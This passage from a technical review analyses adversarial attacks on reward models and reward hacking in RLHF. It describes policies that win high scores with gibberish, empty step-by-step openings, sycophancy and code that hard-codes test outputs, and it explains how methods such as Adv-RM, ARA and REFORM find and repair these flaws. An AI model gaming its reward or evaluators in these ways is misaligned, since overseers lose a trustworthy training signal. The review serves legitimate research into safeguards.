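The attackers trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Zhang and colleagues then tested them on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each, and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The targets were two 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen.

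| Text scored | Llama-based target: average score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based target: average score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The permutation attack's responses scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's on the Llama-based reward model. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the attack's gibberish to GPT-5's response.

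One test prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages. The Llama-based reward model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

#### What the random tokens rule out

The random responses test whether reward models give some meaningless text high scores by chance. Each response was a string of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, which makes it very unlike the training data. None of them beat GPT-5 when scored by the Llama-based reward model.

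No feasible amount of random sampling would have closed the gap either. For a typical prompt, the eight random strings scored between −4.16 and −2.33. If such scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, and a random string would have to score more than 30 standard deviations above the average to match a typical GPT-5 answer.

Scrambling alone does not produce the high scores. Before training, the permuted responses averaged −18.15, worse than random tokens, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The table stayed the same throughout, so the rise to 43.78 came from changes in what the attacker wrote. The reward model handles most gibberish correctly but fails on particular patterns that reinforcement learning can find, so testing it only on random noise would not have revealed the problem.

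However, the attacker's text differs from the random strings in several ways. It is highly repetitive and uses a small set of fragments. Shuffling the tokens of a successful attack would show whether the model responds to the fragments themselves or to their arrangement, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this test.

In the experiment with mismatched vocabularies, Qwen's vocabulary was longer than Llama's, so the program replaced every token ID beyond the end of Llama's list with the last valid ID. That ID probably corresponds to the reserved placeholder that appears repeatedly in the published example. Reward models are unlikely to see such a placeholder in training, so they may score it arbitrarily, and a developer could filter it out. The permutation experiment is a cleaner demonstration because it left special tokens in place and its example consists of ordinary fragments.

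#### Why some attacks on the Qwen-based model failed

The permutation attack failed in 57 of 800 attempts against the Qwen-based model, and 48 of those failures came from six prompts on which all eight attempts failed. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of failing, this pattern would essentially never happen.

The attacker's eight responses to a prompt typically scored between 14.04 and 15.49, so repeated attempts were nearly equivalent. GPT-5's scores varied much more, with 14.38 and 18.50 in the two published examples. The attacker's success on a prompt therefore depended largely on GPT-5's score.

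#### The effect of length

Zhang and colleagues also cut the successful responses short to see how much text the attack required. They used responses from the attack with mismatched vocabularies against the Llama-based model, and scored each one after every 256 tokens. The shortest pieces had negative scores. The average was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but more than 30 at the full 2,048.

They infer that the high reward depends on length, but a pattern in the last 256 tokens that raises the score wherever it appears could explain the result equally well. A reward model of this kind typically computes its score from its internal state at the end of the text, and the attacker learned only from scores for finished responses, which could run to 2,048 tokens. A response cut off earlier therefore ends at a point that the attacker never had reason to optimise. Adding those last tokens to a short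 answer would test which explanation is right.

Limiting response length would block the trick if it requires a long response. But if it requires only the right ending, an attacker trained with a shorter limit would probably find one.

### Models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, whereas the reward models discussed so far give one score to a whole response. Given the question and the solution up to step i, it returns a score r_i for that step. Developers use such models mainly for mathematics, where step scores can show which part of a policy's solution went wrong.

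Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two families of process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from the current step, so the solution's score is the score of its last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the solution's score is the lowest score of any step.

They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. They used no second model and no adversarial objective. A developer would train a policy the same way to make it reason better.

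With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, on a scale that ends at 1, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. (Tiwari and colleagues' summary speaks of rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but their detailed results give the higher reward only for Qwen.)

The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but incorrect reasoning. The one trained against Qwen answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a model that checks for errors has nothing to penalise.

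#### How much of the gain was style?

To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training. The remaining gain can't have reflected much improvement in reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems was so low.

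Before the training experiment, they had edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rephrasing lowered the scores by only 0.02 on average for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.01 for Qwen, which suggested that style had little effect on either model's scores. Training then found wordings that had a larger effect on the smaller Skywork model's scores and that ordinary rephrasing rarely produces.

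Some of the edits did hint at the weaknesses that training later exposed. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted a false assumption into a solution, the Skywork model's score fell by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen. When they deleted the question, Qwen's score fell by only 0.07. A model that scores a solution almost the same without the question is unlikely to penalize a policy for failing to answer it.

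#### One search failed where another succeeded

Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the same models with a gradient search, which uses a model's internal calculations to choose tokens that raise its score. They added up to 100 tokens to solutions that contained errors. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 for the smaller Skywork model but only from 0.29 to 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter version, and it fell from 0.66 to 0.44 for Qwen.

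Qwen looks robust on this test alone, but reinforcement learning drove its score to the maximum almost immediately. The results probably differ because the gradient search had to keep the faulty solution, and under Qwen's rule a single bad step determines the whole solution's score. A policy trained with reinforcement learning writes its own text, so it can leave out every step, including the faulty ones.

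#### Is the test fair to process reward models?

The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the competition problems were far too hard for it. It could raise its reward by exploiting errors in the scores but had little chance of raising it by solving the problems. The experiment shows that these errors are easy to reach, but it is weaker evidence of how a more capable policy would behave on problems it can sometimes solve.

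In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using their own process reward model. When the policy maximised the sum of its step scores, the usual method, training collapsed by step 25. When they scored each response by its worst step instead, the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Reward hacking still set in at step 270, and they saw it in every run that relied on process rewards alone.

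Their policies ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, which is close to what Tiwari and colleagues saw with Qwen. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happens because a process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for each step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. It can therefore score "Let's solve this step by step" as a good first step even when the response ends there.

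### What do the weaknesses have in common?

Repeated prompts, missing punctuation, programming terms and empty openings look very different, but a policy can use any of them on almost any prompt without knowing the answer. They share this trait partly because reinforcement learning tends to miss errors specific to one question.

The training data may also explain some of these weaknesses. In a typical preference pair, both responses are real attempts to answer the question, and the reward model learns what separates the better attempt from the worse one. It may never be trained on a pair in which one response is not an attempt at all. A repeated prompt is fluent and on topic, and an empty opening contains no mistakes, so each can score well on qualities the model learned to reward. This is a guess, but it would explain Skywork's and Qwen's failures better than it would explain the gibberish,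 which has no obvious merit.

Other kinds of evaluator have similar weaknesses. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes policies that learned to list cases one by one because the check on a logic task rewarded it. Trained attackers can also find subtler tricks. Beigi and colleagues trained one that learned sycophancy and code gaming.

### Does a high benchmark rank help?

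All the attacked models had good reputations. Adv-RM's targets were among the top models on RewardBench, and TOMPA's Llama-based target ranked first on its successor, RewardBench 2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the Llama-based target also scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 67.6 for a version of the older 27B Skywork model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge substance when the style of the responses varies.

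These scores are correct, but they come mostly from ordinary responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. It also finds that accuracy predicts performance in best-of-n sampling. This difference makes sense because best-of-n with a modest n chooses among ordinary responses, while training can move the policy far from them.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model with no hidden errors, one that ranks every response correctly, can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

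The published attacks cover only a handful of reward models, nearly all of them near the top of the benchmark rankings, so they don't show that rank and robustness are unrelated. Showing that would require attacking many models of different ranks with the same method and effort.

### What does a single example leave open?

One bad response with a high score proves that the reward model makes an error, but it doesn't show which feature of the response raised the score. For example, the 340B Nemotron gave high scores to some unpunctuated answers. The lack of punctuation may have raised those scores, or punctuation may have had no effect and something else about the answers, such as their wording, raised them.

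Stripping the punctuation from ordinary answers and scoring them again would help to explain why the trick works. If the scores rose, the model would be rewarding the lack of punctuation, and if they stayed the same, it would be ignoring punctuation. If they fell, the trick would have to depend on something else in the attacker's answers. Bukharin and colleagues do not report such a test.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran tests of this kind on the Llama-based model that TOMPA attacked. They had language models rewrite responses to change only one feature, as far as possible, and averaged the change in score over many prompts. They note that the specific adversarial examples earlier searches found don't easily translate into descriptions of a general bias.

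In one of their cases, a response contained a typing error, and their program produced the hypothesis that the reward model gives higher scores to text with spelling mistakes. But adding mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 on average. The program then tested variations. Repeated words lowered the score by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. Someone who had looked only at the original response would probably have attributed its score to the wrong feature.

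Wang and colleagues found a larger effect for invented facts. When the prompt asked about an event that never happened, adding false details raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time. On average, these features have far smaller effects than TOMPA's 26-point lead over GPT-5, as one would expect, since TOMPA optimises the whole text rather than changing a single feature.

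Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of bias inside reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They compared a reward model's internal state on wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers, and took the average difference as a direction that represents length. Then they removed the state's component along that direction before the model computed its score. The length bias shrank, which is evidence that the direction helped cause it. The same method reduced biases about expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but it worked poorly for sycophancy and for preferences about the writing styles of particular language models.

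They also found that a bias can reverse from one generation of reward models to the next. An older model favoured wordy answers, as the literature would suggest. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

#### How often would the error matter?

An attacker's success rate measures how reliably it can produce an error once trained, not how often the error occurs in ordinary use. A chatbot with a normal vocabulary has almost no chance of writing TOMPA's gibberish, and the reward model can't reward text the chatbot never writes. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about the features they found, because some are very unlike anything a chatbot would write at the start of training.

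The responses Adv-RM finds are closer to ordinary text, but a policy may still produce them only if it is trained to look for them. The over-optimised policy in the synthetic experiment seldom made errors as serious as the ones in these responses.

The evidence is more direct for process reward models. Tiwari and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both trained policies in the ordinary way, to maximise the reward with no adversarial objective, and these policies ended up giving empty answers. In the run against Qwen, this took fewer than 100 steps.

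## Which errors does a search for disagreement miss, and what can find them?

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks a chatbot to confirm it. One response praises the user's knowledge and agrees. It is two standard deviations worse than an average response, but R1 overrates flattery and scores it 1.5. Whether Adv-RM finds this error depends on how R2 scores the same response. The scores below are invented, with T(x) = 0 and λ = 10.

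| R2's error on the flattering response | R1 | R2 | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as large as R1's | 1.5 | 1.4 | −12.5 |
| Smaller than R1's | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.5 | −2 | 21.5 |

In the first row, the attacker gets a lower reward for flattery than for an average response that just passes the threshold, whose gap is near zero. Training therefore makes flattery rarer and moves the attacker away from the error.

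The search also misses the response in the second row. The two models' scores for it differ by 1.5 points, but Adv-RM's filter requires a gap of about 18 when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.9. With a large λ, the search finds a bad response only if R2 gives it a low score, not just a lower score than R1 does.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss responses that all the reward models overrate. Adv-RM's success rates don't measure how common such responses are, since a search could reach 100% while missing most of the target reward model's errors.

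### Do reward models make the same mistakes?

Reward models can share an error because they learned it from the same labels, or because they started from similar language models and extrapolate in similar ways. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied the effect of the starting model. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they trained five reward models from each version, using different fine-tuning seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

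The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in best-of-n sampling. The response that one reward model scored highest got lower scores from the others, and the drop was considerably larger for models from a different pretraining run. Given 16 responses, two models from different runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

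Reward models with the same pretraining share some of their overestimates, and a search for disagreement misses these even when the models are fine-tuned with different seeds. In Adv-RM's synthetic experiment, R1 and R2 both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the experiment could not reveal errors that both models inherited from Llama.

Varying the pretraining seed helped but did not solve the problem. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, responses picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

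Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies against the ensembles whose members had different pretraining, and looked for patterns the policies had learned. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. A summarising policy doubled the length of its summaries and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual members learned the same patterns. The members all rewarded these patterns, so averaging their scores did not help, and a search for disagreement would not have found them either.

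Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This probably happens with length, since the preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer than the rejected ones.

Adv-RM can find errors only where reward models disagree, so it misses unfamiliar responses on which they make the same mistake. Its premise that reward models diverge on unfamiliar responses still holds in part. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of a policy's responses agreed less and less as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

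#### Errors that come from the labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reached a more optimistic conclusion the same year. It used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and one of its methods rewarded the policy with the lowest of the five scores. This prevents reward hacking as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score never declined under this method, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning, preventing a decline also required a small KL penalty.

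The source of the labels probably explains part of the difference. In those experiments a gold model supplied the preferences, so the labels were right by definition. The team also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, but random flips don't favour flattery or length. Human labellers can systematically prefer such features, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preferences. Adv-RM's synthetic experiment has the same limitation, since its gold model also supplied the labels.

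Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences, and one of their comparisons suggests that some errors came from the labels. They evaluated the trained policies with a larger T5 reward model, which had learned from the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, which had not. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, probably because the larger reward model had learned some of the biases that the policies were exploiting.

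#### Does a model from another developer help?

Recent studies of language models suggest that it helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 349 models on multiple-choice questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would raise the figure even for unrelated models, but the models still share those errors.

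A regression in the same study estimates about 40% agreement between two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures. A shared developer adds 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture adds 7.6. Choosing a model that differs in both respects therefore removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the regression accounted for developer and architecture. A more accurate R2 can still share fewer of R1's errors, because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one candidate for R2 is wrong on 30% of the responses that R1 gets wrong, and half of those mistakes match R1's. It shares 15% of R1's errors. A more accurate candidate that is wrong on 20% of them, with 60% of its mistakes matching R1's, shares 12%.

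*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini come from different companies, but their errors on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong at once, but this applies to people too. Neither study tested reward models, but developers build those from language models, so reward models from different companies probably still share many errors.

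### Auditing the reward model's activations

Beigi and colleagues try to avoid the problem by not using a second reward model. In their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a small classifier called the Auditor checks for signs of exploitation inside the reward model. It takes the reward model's activations just before the final score, a list of 4,096 numbers, and outputs A, the estimated probability that the response is genuinely good. If the reward model gives a helpful answer and a flattering one the same score but represents them differently, the Auditor can learn to tell them apart.

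Beigi and colleagues tested this on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with almost equal reward scores, which averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.82 for the genuine responses and 0.19 for the exploits. GPT-4, which judged the text alone, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

#### How the Auditor learns

The Auditor trains against the Hacker, a policy that starts as a copy of the chatbot that developers will later train. The Hacker maximises

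R(x, y) + λ_A · log A(x, y) − KL penalty

The weight λ_A is 0.5, so a response with A = 0.9 loses about 0.05 points and one with A = 0.01 loses 2.3. The Hacker must therefore produce responses that score highly and that the Auditor rates as genuine.

The Auditor's examples of genuine responses are the ones that people preferred in the original dataset. Its examples of exploits are the Hacker's current responses and up to 1,000 stored old ones. The Hacker updates five times for each Auditor update. After the first 200 steps, the Auditor trains only while the Hacker is fooling it, which keeps the Auditor from getting too far ahead.

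In the second stage, an ordinary chatbot trains on the reward

R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

The exponent γ is 2 for sycophancy and excessive length, and 3 for cheating on code. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.73 if A is 0.9 and 0.04 if A is 0.2. Multiplying by A^γ makes sense only if rewards are positive, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would raise it. The scale appears to run from 0 to 1, since the reported scores are near 0.9.

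When Beigi and colleagues also gave the Hacker this multiplied reward, the share of verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%. This happened because excellent answers also have a high R and a high A, so the Hacker was partly learning to write well.

#### Comparison with Adv-RM

In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, ARA did better than Adv-RM. In the table, sycophancy is the share of cases in which the chatbot gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. Code gaming is the share of solutions that GPT-4 judged to exploit the visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The last two rows show results for weakened versions of ARA.

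| Method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF with PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| ARA, Auditor trained with a simpler loss | 40.6% | 26.2% |
| ARA, Auditor without a trained representation | 47.8% | 42.6% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that reward models share because of their training data. The evidence on ensembles makes this plausible, but the results don't establish it.

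Adv-RM reduced sycophancy by 20 points from 67.6%, almost two thirds of ARA's reduction. For code gaming, it achieved a little over half of ARA's reduction. If R1 and R2 had fully shared the error on flattery, Adv-RM would have found no flattering responses to retrain on, and sycophancy might have stayed near 67.6%. Shared biases therefore limit Adv-RM only partly, if at all.

Even that inference is uncertain, because a method can reduce sycophancy without training on examples of it. In earlier experiments with Llama-2-7B, Beigi and colleagues trained ARA only on excessive length, and sycophancy fell from 72.4% to 42.1%. Adv-RM may also have reduced sycophancy by correcting other errors.

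ARA's advantage could also have other causes. Its Hacker has a KL penalty, which Adv-RM's attacker probably lacked. Another difference is that Adv-RM retrains the reward model on the responses it finds, whereas ARA leaves the reward model unchanged and lowers the reward for suspicious responses as the chatbot trains. Beigi and colleagues also report results for fine-tuning the reward model on the Hacker's responses. These indicate that part of ARA's lead over Adv-RM comes from better examples and part from the lowered rewards. Shared biases could explain only the part that comes from better examples.

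The weakened versions in the table support this reading. They had the same difficult examples and, like the full method, used no second reward model. But without a trained representation, the Auditor did no better than Adv-RM on sycophancy and worse on code gaming. ARA's lead over Adv-RM therefore depends on how well the Auditor has learned to detect exploits, not just on doing without a second model.

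The Adv-RM baseline is also hard to interpret because Beigi and colleagues do not say which second reward model it used, what λ was or how many rounds of retraining it had. These choices matter because most attacks in Bukharin and colleagues' ablation failed when the two models had equal weights, and because a second model trained on the same preference data would share more errors with the target than an unrelated one.

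Scoring the Hacker's flattering responses with the second model from the Adv-RM baseline would test the explanation directly and take little compute. If that model also scored them highly, the two reward models would share the error. Beigi and colleagues do not report such a test.

#### What the Auditor misses

The Auditor learns what a genuine response looks like from the responses that people preferred. If the labellers liked flattery, some of those responses are flattering, and the Auditor learns to accept them. It may still detect the Hacker's flattery when that flattery is more extreme than anything in the data. ARA therefore still depends on the labels, although it does not rely on a second reward model.

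Labelling everything the Hacker writes as an exploit also introduces errors, because some of its responses are good. An Auditor trained on these labels may lower the reward for good answers written in a similar style. This did little harm in the published Llama-2 experiments, since helpfulness and coding accuracy were slightly higher with ARA than with ordinary RLHF.

A more serious limitation is that the Auditor mainly detects the kinds of exploit it was trained on. Beigi and colleagues measure detection by the probability that the Auditor gives a random genuine response a higher estimate than a random exploit, so guessing would give 0.5. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reached 0.82 on sycophancy and 0.77 on excessive length, but only 0.58 on code gaming. Developers therefore have to choose the Hacker's training tasks in advance, and may miss exploits that arise only in other tasks.

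### Generating responses from rejected examples

Another way to know that a response is bad is to generate it with a model trained to write bad responses. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), swaps the preferred and rejected responses in every preference pair and trains a policy on the swapped pairs, so the policy learns to write the kind of response that people rejected. REFORM then steers the policy's output towards high scores from the target reward model.

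The steering works one token at a time. The program takes the policy's five most probable next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

R(x, text so far + token) + α · log π⁻(token)

Here π⁻ is the policy trained on the swapped preferences, and the term weighted by α keeps the text fluent. The reward model has to score unfinished text, which it was not trained to do, but Pathmanathan and Huang cite evidence that these scores are usable. A finished response counts as an error if it outscores the response that people preferred. The procedure needs no second reward model, so it can find errors that all reward models share.

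REFORM also finds good responses that the reward model underrates, which Adv-RM does not attempt. It does this by steering a policy trained on the original preferences towards low scores. In one example, a user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal with erratic capital letters and 2.1 to a response that described ways to carry out the attack.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, using reward models built on Mistral 7B. REFORM found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or prompting a language model to change particular attributes. For overrated bad responses, the kind Adv-RM looks for, it did only about as well as these simpler methods. REFORM found more errors when it considered ten or more tokens at each step instead of five, but the text was less readable.

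They then added corrected examples to the training data, increasing its size by 10%. On average, the new reward models handled padding, repetition and misspelled words better, but not odd capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other.

Pathmanathan and Huang's method depends even more directly on the labels than ARA does. If labellers preferred flattery, the policy trained on swapped preferences learns to write blunt answers. A blunt, correct answer with a high score would then count as an error, and retraining would train the reward model to score it lower. The labels also record only which of two answers people preferred. In one published example, both answers explain how to steal personal data, and people chose the less bad one, so a response in the preferred style is not necessarily good.

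REFORM is also limited to reproducing the kinds of faults that appear in the rejected responses. The five-token limit keeps its search close to text that the policy would normally write, so the search is unlikely to find the strange sequences of programming terms that TOMPA found by scrambling text.

### Checking answers against a known solution

In mathematics, a program can often determine that a response is wrong without human preferences. Juneja and colleagues rely on this for their process reward model. Their generator rewrites correct steps from worked solutions. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct.

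The last of these payoffs, like R2 in Adv-RM, stops the generator from earning points with good steps. A program checks whether the step is correct by comparing it with the original. It first confirms that the two are similar, for instance that the new step is between half and twice the original's length. It then tests whether they are algebraically equivalent and give the same numbers, and looks for illegal operations such as division by zero. The program does not rely on a reward model, so it can find a mistake that every reward model would accept.

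The generator's mistakes became subtler over time. On a problem about a die whose numbers change after the first roll, it miscounted the odd faces early in training. Later it did every calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues used the resulting reward model to guide other language models through mathematics problems. They report accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier process reward model. Weighting their published scores equally gives an average gain of about 2.3 points, with improvements in 15 of 20 comparisons.

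The reward model still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem where its conditions do not hold. In one solution, it accepted the use of the alternating series test on a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing such mistakes. The attacker must therefore be able to write an error for the search to find it, even when the check is reliable.

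The generator would also miss the empty answers that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to give, because those answers contain no incorrect step. The method is limited more by its need for worked solutions, which do not exist for tone, style or most advice.

This method could still check for some flattery. If a user states a false belief about a question with a known answer, a program can test whether the response agrees with that belief. An attacker could then earn R1's score only when its response endorses the belief. This would expose the error about antibiotics even if R2 and the original labellers had liked the flattering response. It would not help with exaggerated praise for a poem, because there is no known answer to check against.

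### Choosing the second reward model

For qualities that no program can check, Adv-RM still needs a second reward model, which must differ enough from the target to avoid sharing its errors. But a model that differs too much may give a good response a low score only because it learned from people with different tastes.

Suppose R1 was trained on labels from people who like thorough answers and R2 on labels from people who like short ones. R1 scores a long, correct answer 1.0 and R2 scores it −2, so with λ = 10 its weighted gap is 21. This gap is large enough to pass the filter, and the attacker would learn to write thorough answers. Retraining on them would then teach R1 to give thorough answers lower scores.

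This risk grows quickly as the models become less alike. If their scores follow bell curves, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the number of ordinary responses that pass Adv-RM's filter from about 1 per million to about 3,600 per million. Ordinary responses are mostly competent, so many of those that pass would reflect differences in taste. An attacker that learned to write such responses could produce them far more often.

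Human judgements of Adv-RM's attacks suggest that the problem was limited in practice. For each released target, R2 was a different reward model from the target, and people confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks. Differences in taste could therefore explain at most about a fifth of the attempts, and some of those probably failed for other reasons.

The best second model would share the target's standards but not its sources of error. Developers can get closer to this by starting from a different pretrained model and collecting labels from different people who follow the same instructions. Eisenstein and colleagues had to pretrain their own models to vary the starting point, which is expensive, but developers can now choose among open models from several companies.

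Adv-RM's threshold does not adjust for prompt-specific offsets in R2's scores, but a developer who trains R2 can reduce them. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero. This largely fixes the offset, so a low R2 score is more likely to reflect the response than the prompt.

Before using a candidate, developers can test it on responses they know R1 overrates, such as flattering or padded ones, and count how many it scores well below average. If it scores only 10 of 100 flattering responses that low, a search with it will miss most flattery. Developers should also show people ordinary responses on which R1 and the candidate strongly disagree. If people side with each model about half the time, a low score from the candidate is poor evidence that a response is bad.

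Using several second models would widen the search. The attacker's reward could use the lowest of their scores, so that a low score from any one of them is enough to count a response as bad. The search would then also pick up responses that score low only because of one model's quirks, so people would have to check more of the results. Bukharin and colleagues used only one second model in each attack.

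Adding models helps only with errors that they don't all share. If three models compared with R1 each independently missed 30% of its errors, together they would miss only 2.7%. But if 20% of R1's errors came from biases in labels that all the models had learned from, adding more models trained on those labels would not find these errors. Finding them requires evidence outside the preference data, such as a known answer or new judgements from people with the time and knowledge to check the response. ReQueST's users supplied such judgements for every example, which is the work that Adv-RM's second model was meant to avoid.

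## Does training on the discovered responses repair the reward model?

Retraining a reward model on responses it scored too highly makes it harder to exploit, but a policy that trains against it for long enough can still find errors. In the Adv-RM experiments, policies trained against repaired reward models stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. Later work suggests that after a repair corrects some errors, policies exploit others.

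### From attacks to training pairs

Bukharin and colleagues turn an attack into training data by pairing the adversarial response with an ordinary response from the starting policy to the same prompt, and labeling the ordinary one as preferred. They use only ordinary responses that R1 scores above its average for the prompt, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer poor answers. R1 must also have scored the adversarial response even higher, so every new label contradicts R1's ranking.

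They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train a new attacker to find errors in that model and add its responses to the dataset for the next round. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeds, and they stop.

This procedure uses R1's scores to help choose the preferred responses, even though R1 is the model being repaired. If R1 scores long answers too highly, the ordinary responses it scores above average will tend to be long, and the new pairs may reinforce the bias.

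### The risk of labelling without people

No person reads the pairs before training, so some rejected responses may be at least as good as the preferred ones. In the synthetic experiment, the gold model ranked the adversarial response lower in over 99% of attacks on training prompts, so wrong labels were probably rare.

Wrong labels may be more common with human preferences. People confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on the three released models. At the lower rate, about 210 of every 1,000 pairs would have a rejected response that people did not consider worse. Some of those would be near-ties, which do less harm than reversed labels. However, Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair only on 8-billion-parameter reward models they had trained themselves, not on the released models, and they don't report how many of the labels in that test people would have confirmed.

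Wrong labels do the most damage when they have a common cause, such as R2's bias toward short answers. People could catch many of these errors by reading the pairs, and 1,000 comparisons is a small number compared with the tens of thousands in many preference datasets. Pathmanathan and Huang, whose method REFORM also labels its examples automatically, suggest adding a round of human annotation for the same reason.

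### Effects on policies

The main test of the repair is to train an ordinary policy against the new reward model. Bukharin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first with a gold model as the judge and then with reward models trained on human preferences.

In the experiments with the gold model, policies trained against the repaired reward model reached a higher gold reward and showed little reward hacking. Their responses also did not get much longer, whereas growing length is a common sign of hacking. These policies did at least as well as those trained with any of the alternatives, including ensembles that averaged several models' scores or subtracted the spread. The repair mostly prevented the later decline in gold reward, and raised its peak during training only slightly.

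This result makes sense because the best point in ordinary training comes before hacking takes over. Until then, the policy writes fairly ordinary responses, which the repaired reward model ranks much as it did before. A developer who knew exactly when to stop would therefore gain little from the repair. But developers usually have no gold reward they can use to decide when to stop, so a longer safe period is still useful.

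In the experiments with human preferences, policies stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70B Nemotron reward model judged the policies' responses to 128 prompts. No people judged the trained policies, which is a weakness because Llama 405B had missed most of the successful attacks on the 70B model.

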